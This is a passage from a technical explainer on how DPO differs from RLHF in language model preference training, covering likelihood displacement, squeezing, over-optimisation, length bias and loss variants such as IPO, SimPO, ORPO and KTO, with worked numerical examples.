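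Shi and colleagues tested their predictions on GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, using a separate harmlessness model as the true reward. When they froze the first half of the policy's layers and gave RLHF the true reward, RLHF did better than online DPO. When they trained all of the policy's layers but only the last block and scoring layer of the reward model, online DPO did better.

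Their explanation for an older result is less convincing. They suggest that DPO beat PPO on film reviews in the original DPO paper because the reward model was weak. But DPO also beat the version of PPO that was trained on the true scores, so the more likely cause is imperfect optimisation, which the theory assumes does not occur.

### How the choice of comparisons can mislead DPO

In the example above, DPO fails to improve the policy but doesn't make it worse. Gopalan and colleagues point out that this result depends on an unusually symmetrical reward, and they construct a case in which DPO does make the policy worse.

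They describe DPO as a projection. With three answers, any set of rewards is a point in three-dimensional space. A policy with one parameter can express only a curve through that space, and the true rewards usually lie off the curve. DPO chooses the reward on the curve that minimises

$$\sum_{i,j} n_{ij}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^*_{ij} \,\|\, \hat p_{ij}\big),$$

where $n_{ij}$ is the number of comparisons between answers $i$ and $j$, $p^*_{ij}$ is the true chance that people prefer $i$, and $\hat p_{ij}$ is the chance that the policy's implicit reward predicts. Unless the policy can express the true reward, DPO has to accept errors on some pairs to reduce errors on others, and the counts determine which pairs it gets right.

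In their example, A, B and C have rewards of 2, 3 and 1. Each reward is 2 higher than in our earlier three-answer example, so people's preferences are the same. The policy is the one-parameter policy above, and the reference model again gives each answer a probability of one third. Suppose beta is 1 and almost all the comparisons are between A and C. People prefer A to C 73% of the time, and DPO matches this by setting $\theta$ to 1. That doubles A's probability but cuts the probability of B, the best answer, from 0.33 to 0.09. The policy now favours A, the second-best answer, and its average reward falls from 2 to 1.85, even though the labels are clean and unlimited.

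We can work out the result for other sets of comparisons in the same way:

| Training | $\theta$ | Probabilities of A, B, C | Average reward | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| DPO, almost all pairs A and C | 1.00 | 0.67, 0.09, 0.24 | 1.85 | 1.58 |
| DPO, equal numbers of each pair | −0.43 | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 2.17 | 2.11 |
| DPO, almost all pairs A and B | −0.50 | 0.19, 0.51, 0.31 | 2.20 | 2.12 |
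| DPO, almost all pairs B and C | −2.00 | 0.02, 0.87, 0.12 | 2.75 | 2.09 |
| RLHF with the true reward | −1.00 | 0.09, 0.66, 0.25 | 2.42 | 2.15 |

When B and C dominate, DPO gets more reward than RLHF but moves too far from the reference model, so it scores lower on the shared objective. Gopalan and colleagues prove their result for large values of beta, which keep the policy near the reference model. In this example, the result holds for any beta because a positive $\theta$ always lowers the average reward. It also doesn't depend on gaps in the reference model's coverage, since that model gives every answer a good chance.

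The comparison favors RLHF, because RLHF has an accurate reward model while DPO has a single parameter. If we limited the reward model to the same curve, it would fit the same wrong reward from the same unbalanced comparisons, and RLHF would learn the same bad policy. The example is therefore an instance of the case Shi and colleagues describe, in which the policy is limited but the reward model is adequate. We also can't infer from it how large the effect is in a network with billions of parameters.

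Gopalan and colleagues propose a fix, AuxDPO, which uses the fact that some changes to a reward don't affect how RLHF trains a limited policy. Near the reference in this example, RLHF's result depends only on the difference between the rewards of A and B, so adding the same amount to both or changing the reward of C has no effect. AuxDPO gives every response in the data a trainable offset, which it adds to the implicit reward inside the DPO loss. A penalty keeps the offsets to changes that wouldn't affect RLHF's result, so here A and B must have the same offset.

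The true preferences now fit exactly. A $\theta$ of −0.5 accounts for the difference between A and B, and the offsets account for how both compare with C. AuxDPO therefore gives −0.5 whichever pairs are compared most often, as long as the comparisons link all three answers. This differs from RLHF's best value of −1.00 because the reasoning behind the offsets is accurate only close to the reference. With a beta of 10, both methods would give about −0.05.

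They also trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro. The starting model answered 25.4% of the questions correctly. DPO raised this to 27.1%, and AuxDPO raised it to 39.3%. AuxDPO's offsets might have helped for other reasons, such as by absorbing noisy labels, so the larger gain doesn't prove that DPO scored lower because of its limited choice of rewards.

### Does a poor reference model break the equivalence?

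Under Yang and colleagues' condition for equivalence, the best RLHF policy must favour the chosen response, which it may not do if the reference model strongly favours the rejected one. Write $\delta$ for the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The best RLHF policy satisfies

$$\delta_{\pi^*} = \delta_{\mathrm{ref}} + \frac{r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)}{\beta}.$$

Suppose the reference model has a $\delta$ of −4, the chosen response's reward is 1 higher than the rejected response's, and beta is 0.5. The best RLHF policy then has a $\delta$ of −4 + 1/0.5 = −2, which violates the condition.

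If labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, people choose the better response 73% of the time. DPO's average gradient is zero when the policy predicts the same percentage, which requires an implicit reward lead of 1. The lead is $0.5 \times (\delta + 4)$, so DPO's best solution also has a $\delta$ of −2. Both methods therefore share an optimum, where the worse response is still about 7 times as likely as the better one, down from about 55 times.

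In an appendix, Yang and colleagues accept that DPO's derivation holds whatever the sign of $\delta$. They instead attribute the difference to DPO's optimum, which they argue is an infinite $\delta$ because the loss on a pair keeps falling as $\delta$ rises. That is true if every label favours the same response. In the example, 27% of the labels favour the other response, and the loss on those labels increases with $\delta$, so the optimum is finite.

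Real datasets often have just one label per pair, so the paper's claim describes a practical risk. But a flexible enough reward model trained on the same one-sided labels would also increase the gap between its scores without limit, and the best RLHF policy would follow those scores. The paper's theorem compares RLHF given the true reward with DPO given one-sided labels, so the difference comes from the information each method receives.

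The shared ranking failure seems to be common. Yang and colleagues calculated that their condition failed on 45.5% of preference pairs for Llama 3 8B Instruct at a beta of 0.1. The exact figure depends on the scale of the rewards, and their scores don't seem to be on the Bradley-Terry scale. The average reward gap divided by beta was only 0.20, so the gap itself was about 0.02, which on that scale would mean that people choose the better response only 50.5% of the time. Still, even a gap of 1 would raise $\delta$ by only 10, and the reference model's values of $\delta$ had a standard deviation of 47.

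Their alternative, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), adds a term to the RLHF objective that directly rewards a higher $\delta$. To test it with poor reference models, they fine-tuned Llama on rejected responses from 20% to 40% of the data. Starting from these models, DPO achieved length-controlled win rates of 15.5% to 17.2% on AlpacaEval 2, while CPO achieved 24.3% to 27.6%. With the original model as the reference, and an older GPT-4 model as the judge, CPO led by only 26.6% to 25.1%. CPO has a different optimum from the one that DPO and RLHF share. Its gains suggest that the usual objective works badly with a poor reference model, which would be a problem for RLHF too.

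### Why a policy may be harder to learn than a reward

The arguments so far assume unlimited data. With limited data, the two methods may differ because a policy has to learn something more complicated than a reward model does.

A reward model sees the whole response before giving its score. The policy chooses one token at a time, so it needs to account for how the response is likely to continue. Shi and colleagues write the best policy's choice of the next token as

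$$\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\, e^{q^*(y_t)/\beta}.$$

For the last token, $q^*$ is the reward of the finished response. For an earlier token, it is beta times the logarithm of the average of $e^{q^*/\beta}$ over the next tokens that the reference model might generate.

In the example of the beginner's question about the Python loop, suppose a correct explanation has a reward of 1 and anything else 0. The reference model gives a correct explanation 90% of the time after it starts by describing what deletion does to the list, but only 10% of the time after it starts with "Try this". With a beta of 1, the first opening has a $q^*$ of $\log(0.9e + 0.1)$, or 0.93, and the second a $q^*$ of 0.16. The reward model only has to score whether an explanation is correct, while the policy also has to reflect how often the reference model would reach a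 correct one from each opening. Changing the reference model would therefore change these $q^*$ values even if people's preferences stayed the same.

Shi and colleagues conclude that a policy is more likely to be too limited for its task than a reward model of the same size. If so, the case that favours RLHF would be more common than the case that favours DPO. The conclusion also fits the practice of using small reward models with large policies, as InstructGPT did.

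They also prove a result about the amount of data required. Suppose a network describes a response with $d$ features, but people's preferences depend on only $k$ of them. After $n$ comparisons, the average squared error in the reward difference between two responses is of the order

$$\frac{d}{n} \ \text{ for DPO} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{k \log d}{n} \ \text{ for a reward model.}$$

If 10 features out of 1,000 matter, $k \log d$ is about 69, so DPO would need roughly 14 times as many comparisons as a reward model for the same error, ignoring constant factors. A reward model can take advantage of how few features matter, but DPO can't because $q^*$ mixes the reward with the reference model's behaviour, which may involve all 1,000 features.

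The theorem covers only two-token responses, with the correct weights for the second token already given during training. The $k \log d / n$ error also requires restricting the search to rewards with at most $k$ relevant features, which takes too much computation when there are many possible combinations. For a practical alternative, Shi and colleagues prove only an error of order $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$. Their proof that DPO can't do better than $d/n$ applies once $n$ reaches roughly $d^2$, which is a million comparisons here. At that point, again ignoring constants, the practical method's guaranteed error is about 0.008 and DPO's is about 0.001. So the theorem doesn't establish an advantage for reward models trained with practical methods.

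The advantage also depends on how few features matter. Shi and colleagues cite a study in which a good reward model used between 4.2% and 7.5% of its features. If 50 of 1,000 features matter, or 5%, the factor of 14 falls to about 3.

Their experiment gives more direct support. They trained GPT-2 Large on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, either with DPO or as an ordinary reward model. The reward model learned more from small datasets, whether the labels recorded which response was better overall or which was safer.

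### The puzzle of the extra step

Policies trained through a reward model often beat policies trained directly on the human comparisons, which is surprising from the point of view of information theory. The data processing inequality states that processing data can't add information about its source. A reward model trained on the comparisons therefore can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons do. Sampling new responses doesn't add any either, because the reward model scores them instead of a person.

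*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* reproduces this gap with very few differences between the methods. The researchers trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. They trained a reward model and an offline DPO policy from the same SFT model, using the same human comparisons. For online DPO, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the reward model selected the best and worst as a training pair. The loss and settings stayed the same, so only the data changed. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online policy's win rate was about 10 to 12 percentage points higher.

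The number of updates doesn't explain the gap, because both policies were updated the same number of times. A round of online training with no new human labels even improved a model that had already been trained with offline DPO. The researchers considered five possible explanations and found problems with each.

One possible explanation is that offline DPO controls drift from the reference model less well. But both versions used the same penalty, and earlier studies had found that adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO did not close the whole gap.

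Another possible explanation is that extra samples make optimisation easier even if they add no information, just as filling in more squares makes a Sudoku easier. To test this, the researchers added prompts that nearly tripled the amount of online data, but the win rate barely changed.

A round of online training still improved the offline DPO model when the researchers replaced the human comparisons, which covered summaries from many sources, with GPT-4o's choices between pairs of the SFT model's own summaries. This suggests that the results may not differ simply because reward models benefit more from varied data than policies do.

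Reward models judged unfamiliar text better than DPO's implicit reward did, but they also ranked held-out pairs from the same dataset more accurately. On those pairs, a version of the implicit reward without the reference model scored between the two. The reward model had therefore already learned more about familiar text, so better generalisation to new text isn't the underlying cause of the difference.

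The remaining explanation is that fresh samples are valuable in themselves. The researchers rejected it mainly by argument. The labels for those samples come from a reward model trained on the old comparisons, and in principle a program could calculate the best policy for that reward model without sampling.

### Is judging easier than generating?

The researchers propose that people's preferences about summaries follow a fairly simple rule, which a network can learn from fewer examples than it would need to learn to write good summaries. The reward model learns this rule, and online training then finds a policy that does well by it. In effect, RLHF searches only among policies that are best for some simple reward, whereas DPO searches among all the policies the network can represent.

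This is compatible with the proof that every reward has a matching policy. Computing a policy's implicit reward takes only logarithms and a subtraction, while finding the best policy for a given reward requires solving a reinforcement learning problem. Similarly, the product of two large primes determines the primes, but multiplying them is much easier than recovering them. DPO training still has to find the policy that defines the implicit reward.

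Some evidence supports this proposal. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as larger ones, which suggests that judging summaries doesn't need a large network. If the proposal is right, online training should also stop helping when judging is no easier than writing, and the researchers tested this in two ways.

The researchers first asked for two-word summaries, which removes most of the planning involved in writing. Online training then improved the offline DPO model's win rate by only about 1 point. Next, they returned to ordinary summaries but scored them with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a human-written reference summary appear in the same order in the model's summary. A model could score summaries this way only if it had the reference summary, which it could then simply copy. Online training did not improve the score,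 although a second pass of offline DPO raised it slightly, so some improvement was possible.

Both tests fit the proposal, but other explanations predict the same results. When responses are only two words long, the policy can write little that differs from the responses in the dataset, so fresh samples should matter less. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model has no access to the human-written summary of a post it wasn't trained on, so its scores for that post will be inaccurate. Any account in which online training depends on a good reward model therefore predicts that online training will fail in this test. The researchers also didn't measure the complexity of the rule or of the policy independently.

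Zhang and colleagues, who developed DP3O, trained an explicit preference model and DPO's implicit one on randomly reversed labels, using the same underlying network and training settings. The implicit model memorised the random labels completely, while the explicit model did no better than chance.

Researchers have linked this difference to the models' final layers. RLHF's explicit reward model reduces the whole response to one score, so its last layer needs only one weight per feature. DPO's implicit reward model adds up a log-ratio for every token, and its output layer has a weight for each combination of feature and vocabulary token. With 2,500 features and 50,000 tokens, the explicit model's last layer would have 2,500 weights and the implicit model's would have 125 million. A model that can easily fit noise usually needs more data to find a real pattern, so this supports the claim that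 a reward is easier to learn than a policy. The difference may also depend on the training settings, since the explicit model has many weights in its other layers and might memorise the labels with longer training.

### Which explanations are compatible?

The value of fresh responses and the ease of judging can both help explain the difference in results, though they are often presented as rival explanations. Tang and colleagues' shuffling experiment suggests that a good judge helps most when the responses it judges resemble those the policy currently generates. In the summarisation experiments, the online policies were trained with both a good judge and fresh responses.

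Shi and colleagues' analysis suggests why. They show that improving the policy's true objective through a reward model is equivalent to reducing the squared error

$$\mathbb{E}_{y,\,y' \sim \pi}\Big[\big((r^*(y) - r^*(y')) - (\hat r(y) - \hat r(y'))\big)^2\Big],$$

where $r^*$ is the true reward, $\hat r$ is the learned one, and $\pi$ is the best policy for $\hat r$. The average is over responses that this policy writes. Offline training averages its errors over the dataset's responses instead, so it may work hardest on differences that no longer matter to the policy. Fresh responses help without adding information about people's preferences, because they change where training uses the information it has.

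It is harder to tell whether DPO's policy can't express the right reward or can't learn it from the available data, and the summarisation experiments don't settle this. Their policy and reward model share most of a network, but the reward model computes a single score from the last layer, while the policy's reward is a sum of token log-ratios. The two may not be able to express the same rewards, so the kind of failure Gopalan and colleagues describe could produce the same gap.

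More data should eventually eliminate the policy's disadvantage if it only needs more examples, but some of the disadvantage will remain if the policy can't express the right reward. In the summarisation experiments, the gap stayed roughly constant as the researchers varied the amount of training data. They suggest that even the full dataset was far too small for the gap to close. That is possible, but a lasting limit on what the policy can express would produce the same result.

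The random-label experiment instead suggests that lack of data is the more natural explanation, because a model that can memorise arbitrary labels is flexible enough to fit its training pairs. But fitting a fixed set of pairs is easier than expressing the right reward for every possible response, so the same model may lack both data and flexibility.

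## How can DPO training go wrong, and what fixes have been tried?

DPO's loss depends on the gap between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, not on how likely either response is. Suppose the policy starts as a copy of the reference model and gives a chosen response a log-probability of −10 and a rejected one −11. After some training with a beta of 0.1, these have fallen to −12 and −16. The implicit rewards are now −0.2 and −0.5, so the gap is 0.3 and the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.554. But the chosen response is now only about a seventh as likely as before. The loss was the same in the earlier coding example, where the chosen response became more likely.

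Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. Several groups had already seen it in ordinary DPO runs.

Some of the fall is to be expected. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses first, so these responses resemble its typical output. The average change in their log-probability is then roughly

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big),$$

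which can't be positive. In our three-answer example, even the best policy lowers this average, by 0.23. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, repeat this argument and test whether the fall does any harm. On summaries of Reddit posts, quality first rose as the chosen responses became less likely, then declined once they had fallen too far. So a moderate fall can accompany real improvement, and what matters is which responses become more likely instead.

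### Where the lost probability goes

The two responses in the example started with a combined probability of about 0.00006, so other responses could gain almost no probability from them. The harm comes from how the update changes the probabilities of all the other responses, which depend on the same parameters.

Razin and colleagues showed this with one-token answers. They took statements that a model can agree or disagree with, fine-tuned the model on the preferred answers, and then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the preferred token's probability before DPO and after its largest drop, averaged over ten prompts.

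| Model | Preference | Preferred token's probability | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", as well as another form of "no" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "Yes" and "Yeah", as well as other forms of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No" and "Never", as well as other forms of "sure" |

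When the preferred and rejected answers had opposite meanings, the probability mostly shifted to harmless variants such as a lower-case "yes". When they had similar meanings, some of it shifted to an answer that meant the opposite of both. This happened even in training with a single prompt and one-token answers, so long responses and conflicting examples can't be the only causes.

The explanation is in the network's last layer, which holds a vector for each token. A token's score is the dot product of its vector and the network's internal representation of the text, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. A DPO step moves the representation in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's.

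Suppose the vectors have one dimension, with Never at −1.5, No at −1 and Yes at 1. Training the model to prefer No to Never moves the representation by −1 − (−1.5), or +0.5. Each token's score changes by 0.5 times its position, so Never loses 0.75, No loses 0.5 and Yes gains 0.5. No's score rises relative to Never's, as intended, but both fall relative to Yes's. If No started with a probability of 80% and the others with 10% each, No falls to about 70% and Never to 7%, while Yes rises to 24%.

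Real token vectors have many more dimensions, and training changes them too. In a simplified model that treats the internal representations as free parameters, Razin and colleagues prove that displacement gets worse when the chosen and rejected tokens have similar vectors, or when other likely tokens lie in the direction of the difference. For longer responses, they derive a similarity score called CHES. If $S_w$ and $S_l$ are the sums of the network's representations over the chosen and rejected responses, the score is

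$$\mathrm{CHES} = S_w \cdot S_l - \lVert S_w \rVert^2.$$

Models were trained on groups of 512 preference pairs from UltraFeedback, each group with a different score. The higher a group's score, the more the probability of its chosen responses fell, though it rose in the low-scoring groups. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which an earlier paper had suggested as a warning sign, did not predict these drops.

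### The squeezing effect

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) describes another way probability can end up in the wrong place. If a gradient step lowers one token's probability by changing the scores directly, every other token's score rises in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely of them gains the most.

Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20%, 9% and 1%, and training lowers the probability of the last one, the rejected token. With a step size of 1, the new probabilities are about 80%, 14%, 6% and 0.2%. The rejected token's probability could fall by at most 1 percentage point, so nearly all of the leading token's gain came from the two middle tokens, which weren't rejected. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect, and it is strongest when the rejected token was already unlikely.

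DPO also pushes the chosen token up. In this simple model, the two side effects cancel if the chosen and rejected tokens follow the same text, but not once the responses diverge, because their tokens then follow different text.

To test the idea, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs. During DPO, the chosen and rejected responses, rephrasings of both, and several unrelated texts all became less likely. They also looked up the model's most likely token at each position in the chosen response. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. Probability was concentrating on tokens that were already likely, which may explain why models sometimes repeat phrases after long DPO training.

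Their remedy is to fine-tune the model on the rejected responses as well as the chosen ones before DPO, so that the rejected responses are no longer unlikely when DPO starts pushing them down. The model was slightly worse after this fine-tuning, but after four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred its answers to those of the ordinary pipeline 69% of the time, and Claude did so 60% of the time. After two passes, Claude's figure was only 52%, so the size of the benefit depends a good deal on the judge.

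The same analysis gives a reason to train on responses freshly sampled from the model, since these rarely have very low probability. Other fixes weaken the downward push on the rejected response. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) does this using prior knowledge. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images as well as text, finds squeezing when the rejected response is an "easy negative", and attributes it to a gradient that DPO's own weighting doesn't shrink enough. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the effect to directions in which the loss curves sharply, and changes the optimiser to avoid them.

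### Teaching a model to refuse, and getting the opposite

Razin and colleagues also tested whether displacement matters for safety. They tried to train Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused many unsafe requests, to refuse more. Each model wrote two responses to every unsafe prompt in its training set. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and refusals became the chosen responses. If both or neither were refusals, a reward model picked the better one.

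DPO lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. Rates fell similarly on held-out prompts. Nothing in this data rewarded helpfulness, so the drop does not seem to come from the trade-off with helpfulness that safety training often involves.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. These pairs resembled "No over Never", and pushing down one refusal made refusals in general less likely. Razin and colleagues saw the same drop when they trained only on pairs in which neither response refused. The problem could easily arise in practice, because a developer who samples pairs from a fairly safe model to improve it will get many pairs of refusals.

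Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores made refusals increase instead of falling. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented the drop but raised refusals less. Filtering worked when keeping up to about 15% of the pairs, so it discards most of the data.

In Xu and colleagues' safety experiment, dropping similar pairs made the model less helpful. They first removed pairs in which both responses were unsafe, then pairs in which both were safe. The second removal raised the share of safe answers from 80.8% to 95.8%, but lowered the helpfulness score from 2.46 to −2.86, because the pairs of safe responses had taught the model which safe answer was more useful. Razin and colleagues themselves note that DPO has often improved general instruction following, which suggests that displacement is usually harmless there.

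### Responses that no label covers

DPO can also move probability to responses that are not in the preference data. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with three responses and a single label, which marks the first as preferred to the second.

| | First response | Second response | Third response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
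| PPO | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the policy gives the first two responses probabilities $a$ and $b$, the DPO loss is $\log(1 + (b/a)^\beta)$. This is at its minimum whenever $b$ is zero and $a$ is not, so probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 for the three responses give the same loss as 1, 0 and 0. PPO can't give the third response any probability, because the reference model never produces it and the KL divergence would be infinite.

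That last step depends entirely on the zero. A language model gives every response some probability, however small, and DPO's derivation requires this. Suppose we replace the zero with 0.001 and split the rest evenly. At a beta of 0.1, PPO would also make the third response nine times as likely as the first if its reward model scored the third about 0.84 higher. No label covers the third response, so the data don't rule out such a score. The example therefore exaggerates the difference between the methods.

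DPO's weakness doesn't depend on the zero. Our earlier example, in which labellers compared only A and B, had the same gap with an ordinary reference model. Xu and colleagues also found it in practice when they trained small networks on eight prompts with eight possible responses each, leaving many pairs unlabelled. For one group of responses outside the data, DPO raised the probability from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some such responses, but PPO kept them unlikely because it samples from the policy during training and applies the KL penalty to those samples.

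Rafailov and colleagues saw similar behaviour in a toy model that builds a sequence by choosing one of three actions at each step. Training it on one preference pair with DPO, or with the related methods IPO and SLiC, moved substantial probability to sequences outside the pair. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that IPO's loss alone can't prevent this when the data cover only some of the responses. Fresh samples can cover some of the missing responses, but changing the loss on the same pairs does little to fix the gap.

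### Labels that always agree

If every label for a pair favours A over B, the DPO loss keeps falling as A's lead in implicit reward, $u$, grows, so no finite lead minimises it. The policy's ratio of A's probability to B's is the reference model's ratio multiplied by $e^{u/\beta}$. As $u$ grows without limit, B's probability therefore approaches zero, whatever the value of $\beta$. A larger $\beta$ only makes the policy move less for a given lead.

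Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that the labels for a pair of answers can all agree even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer A, three labels will all favour A about half the time, and a single label can't show any disagreement. They ran DPO for 18,000 steps on three answers, with one label for each pair and A winning both of its comparisons. The trained policy always chose A, however large they made beta.

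"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" argues that RLHF is more robust than DPO when the labels always favour the same response, because developers regularise the reward model, which stops its scores from growing without limit. On such labels, DPO's loss keeps rewarding a larger gap between the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses, though real runs stop long before the gap becomes infinite. Conservative DPO gives the gap a finite target. If it assumes that 10% of the labels are reversed, the target is $\log 9$, or about 2.2.

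Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' remedy is IPO, or identity preference optimisation, the squared loss that Tang and colleagues used to compare online and offline training:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \left(\frac{u}{\beta} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

Here $u$ is again the chosen response's lead in implicit reward, and dividing it by $\beta$ gives the lead in log-probability relative to the reference model. IPO penalizes overshooting its target for that lead, $1/(2\beta)$, as much as falling short of it. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equal probability and everyone prefers the first. IPO's optimum gives the first answer a probability of 62% at a beta of 1 and 99.3% at a beta of 0.1. DPO's optimum gives it 100% in both cases.

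IPO's target is relative to the reference model, so IPO shares another of DPO's limits. Chen and colleagues show that if the reference model favours the rejected response by more than the target, the policy can reach zero loss and still favour that response. IPO doesn't prevent likelihood displacement either, and Razin and colleagues found similar results with IPO and DPO.

### Over-optimisation and longer answers

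DPO has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, but it can still over-optimise. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of beta. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the policies moved further from the reference model, their win rates rose and then fell.

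With a small beta, the best results often came a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The model had not yet seen most of the pairs, so repeated examples can't explain the decline that followed. The formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also fit these win rates well, although a simple quadratic in the same distance fit them about equally well.

This probably happens because DPO's implicit reward, like any reward model, is unreliable on text unlike its training data. In RLHF, such errors affect the policy only when it samples text that the reward model scores wrongly. DPO uses the same network as both policy and reward, so an error in the reward is already an error in the policy.

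The smallest model started to decline almost immediately. IPO was less prone to over-optimisation than the other losses, and the largest IPO model showed little or none. Among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward helped predict the win rate. To decide when to stop training, a developer therefore has to generate answers from several checkpoints and judge them.

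DPO can exaggerate response length. Rafailov and colleagues cite earlier work in which DPO models wrote longer and longer responses during training, while their win rates stopped improving after a certain point. Chosen responses tend to be longer, and the implicit reward adds up over tokens. If training makes every token in a pair 1% more likely and beta is 0.1, the implicit reward rises by 0.30 for a chosen response of 300 tokens and by 0.10 for a rejected one of 100 tokens, so the chosen response gains a lead of 0.2 without the policy learning anything about the content.

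In their experiment, length explained more of the variation in the implicit reward for the smallest model than for the larger ones, and more when beta kept the policy close to the reference. They suggest that a model relies on simple features first when it has little capacity or must stay near the reference. Length is worth correcting for, but adding a penalty on it didn't stop over-optimisation. The penalty changed the trade-off between win rate and distance from the reference, and when the policy stayed close to the reference, it produced lower win rates than ordinary DPO.

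### What the variants change

Researchers have proposed dozens of other losses. The simplest change adds the SFT loss on the chosen response, with a weight $\alpha$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x).$$

The chosen response's own probability now matters as well as its lead.

SimPO, or simple preference optimisation, drops the reference model and uses the average log-probability per token:

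$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right).$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens, and $\gamma$ is the margin by which the chosen response's reward should exceed the rejected one's. Taking the average removes the direct link between length and reward, and reflects per-token fluency better than a total does. But without a reference model, nothing in the loss limits how far the model drifts, so developers have to rely on the learning rate and early stopping.

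ORPO, or odds ratio preference optimisation, also needs no reference model, and it combines SFT and preference training in one stage:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} - \lambda \log \sigma\left(\log \frac{\mathrm{odds}_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\mathrm{odds}_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\right), \qquad \mathrm{odds}_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{1 - \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}.$$

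The first term teaches the model to imitate the chosen response, and the second separates it from the rejected one.

KTO, or Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, trains on single responses marked as good or bad, such as by a user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down, instead of on pairs. Its loss compares each response's implicit reward with a baseline derived from an estimate of the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. The loss falls as a good response's reward rises above the baseline, or as a bad response's reward drops below it. It flattens at the extremes, so responses with very high or very low rewards have little effect on training.

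We can calculate how the change from the start of this section affects each loss. The chosen log-probability falls from −10 to −12, and the rejected one falls from −11 to −16. Beta is 0.1 except in SimPO, where it is 2, with a margin of 1 and responses of ten tokens. The SFT term has a weight of 0.1, ORPO's $\lambda$ is 1, and KTO's baseline stays at zero.

| Loss | Before | After | Does the loss favour the change? |
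|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.693 | 0.554 | Yes |
| IPO | 25 | 4 | Yes |
| SimPO | 1.17 | 0.80 | Yes |
| KTO, both responses | 1.00 | 0.93 | Yes |
| DPO with an SFT term | 1.69 | 1.75 | No |
| ORPO | 10.31 | 12.02 | No |

The change raises only the two losses that include an imitation term, and it would lower them too if that term had a small enough weight. KTO does penalise the fall in the chosen response's likelihood, but the larger fall in the rejected response's likelihood lowers the loss by more. The table shows only whether the change raises or lowers each loss for one pair, not how often training produces such a change. Razin and colleagues left testing KTO and ORPO to future work.

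Of the proposals in the previous section, AuxDPO (Gopalan and colleagues) is meant for rewards that the policy can't express, and constrained preference optimization (Yang and colleagues) is meant for reference models that favour the rejected response.

### Do the variants beat a well-tuned DPO?

In the broadest recent test, Li (2026) compared 19 variants of DPO with the original loss and found none significantly better. This is good evidence that no variant has a large general advantage, but with five runs per method, the test could have missed a small improvement. The benchmarks were mathematics problems, so they are unlikely to show whether a variant reduces rambling or keeps a model refusing requests it should refuse.

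Most results that favour a variant come from the group that proposed it, and they depend on how well that group tuned DPO. A new loss can look better simply because its designers tuned it and left DPO at the default settings. In Liu, Liu and Cohan's experiments, lowering beta alone raised the Mistral model's score on AlpacaEval 2 by 2.2 points, which is more than constrained preference optimization's lead over DPO on the same benchmark with an ordinary reference model.

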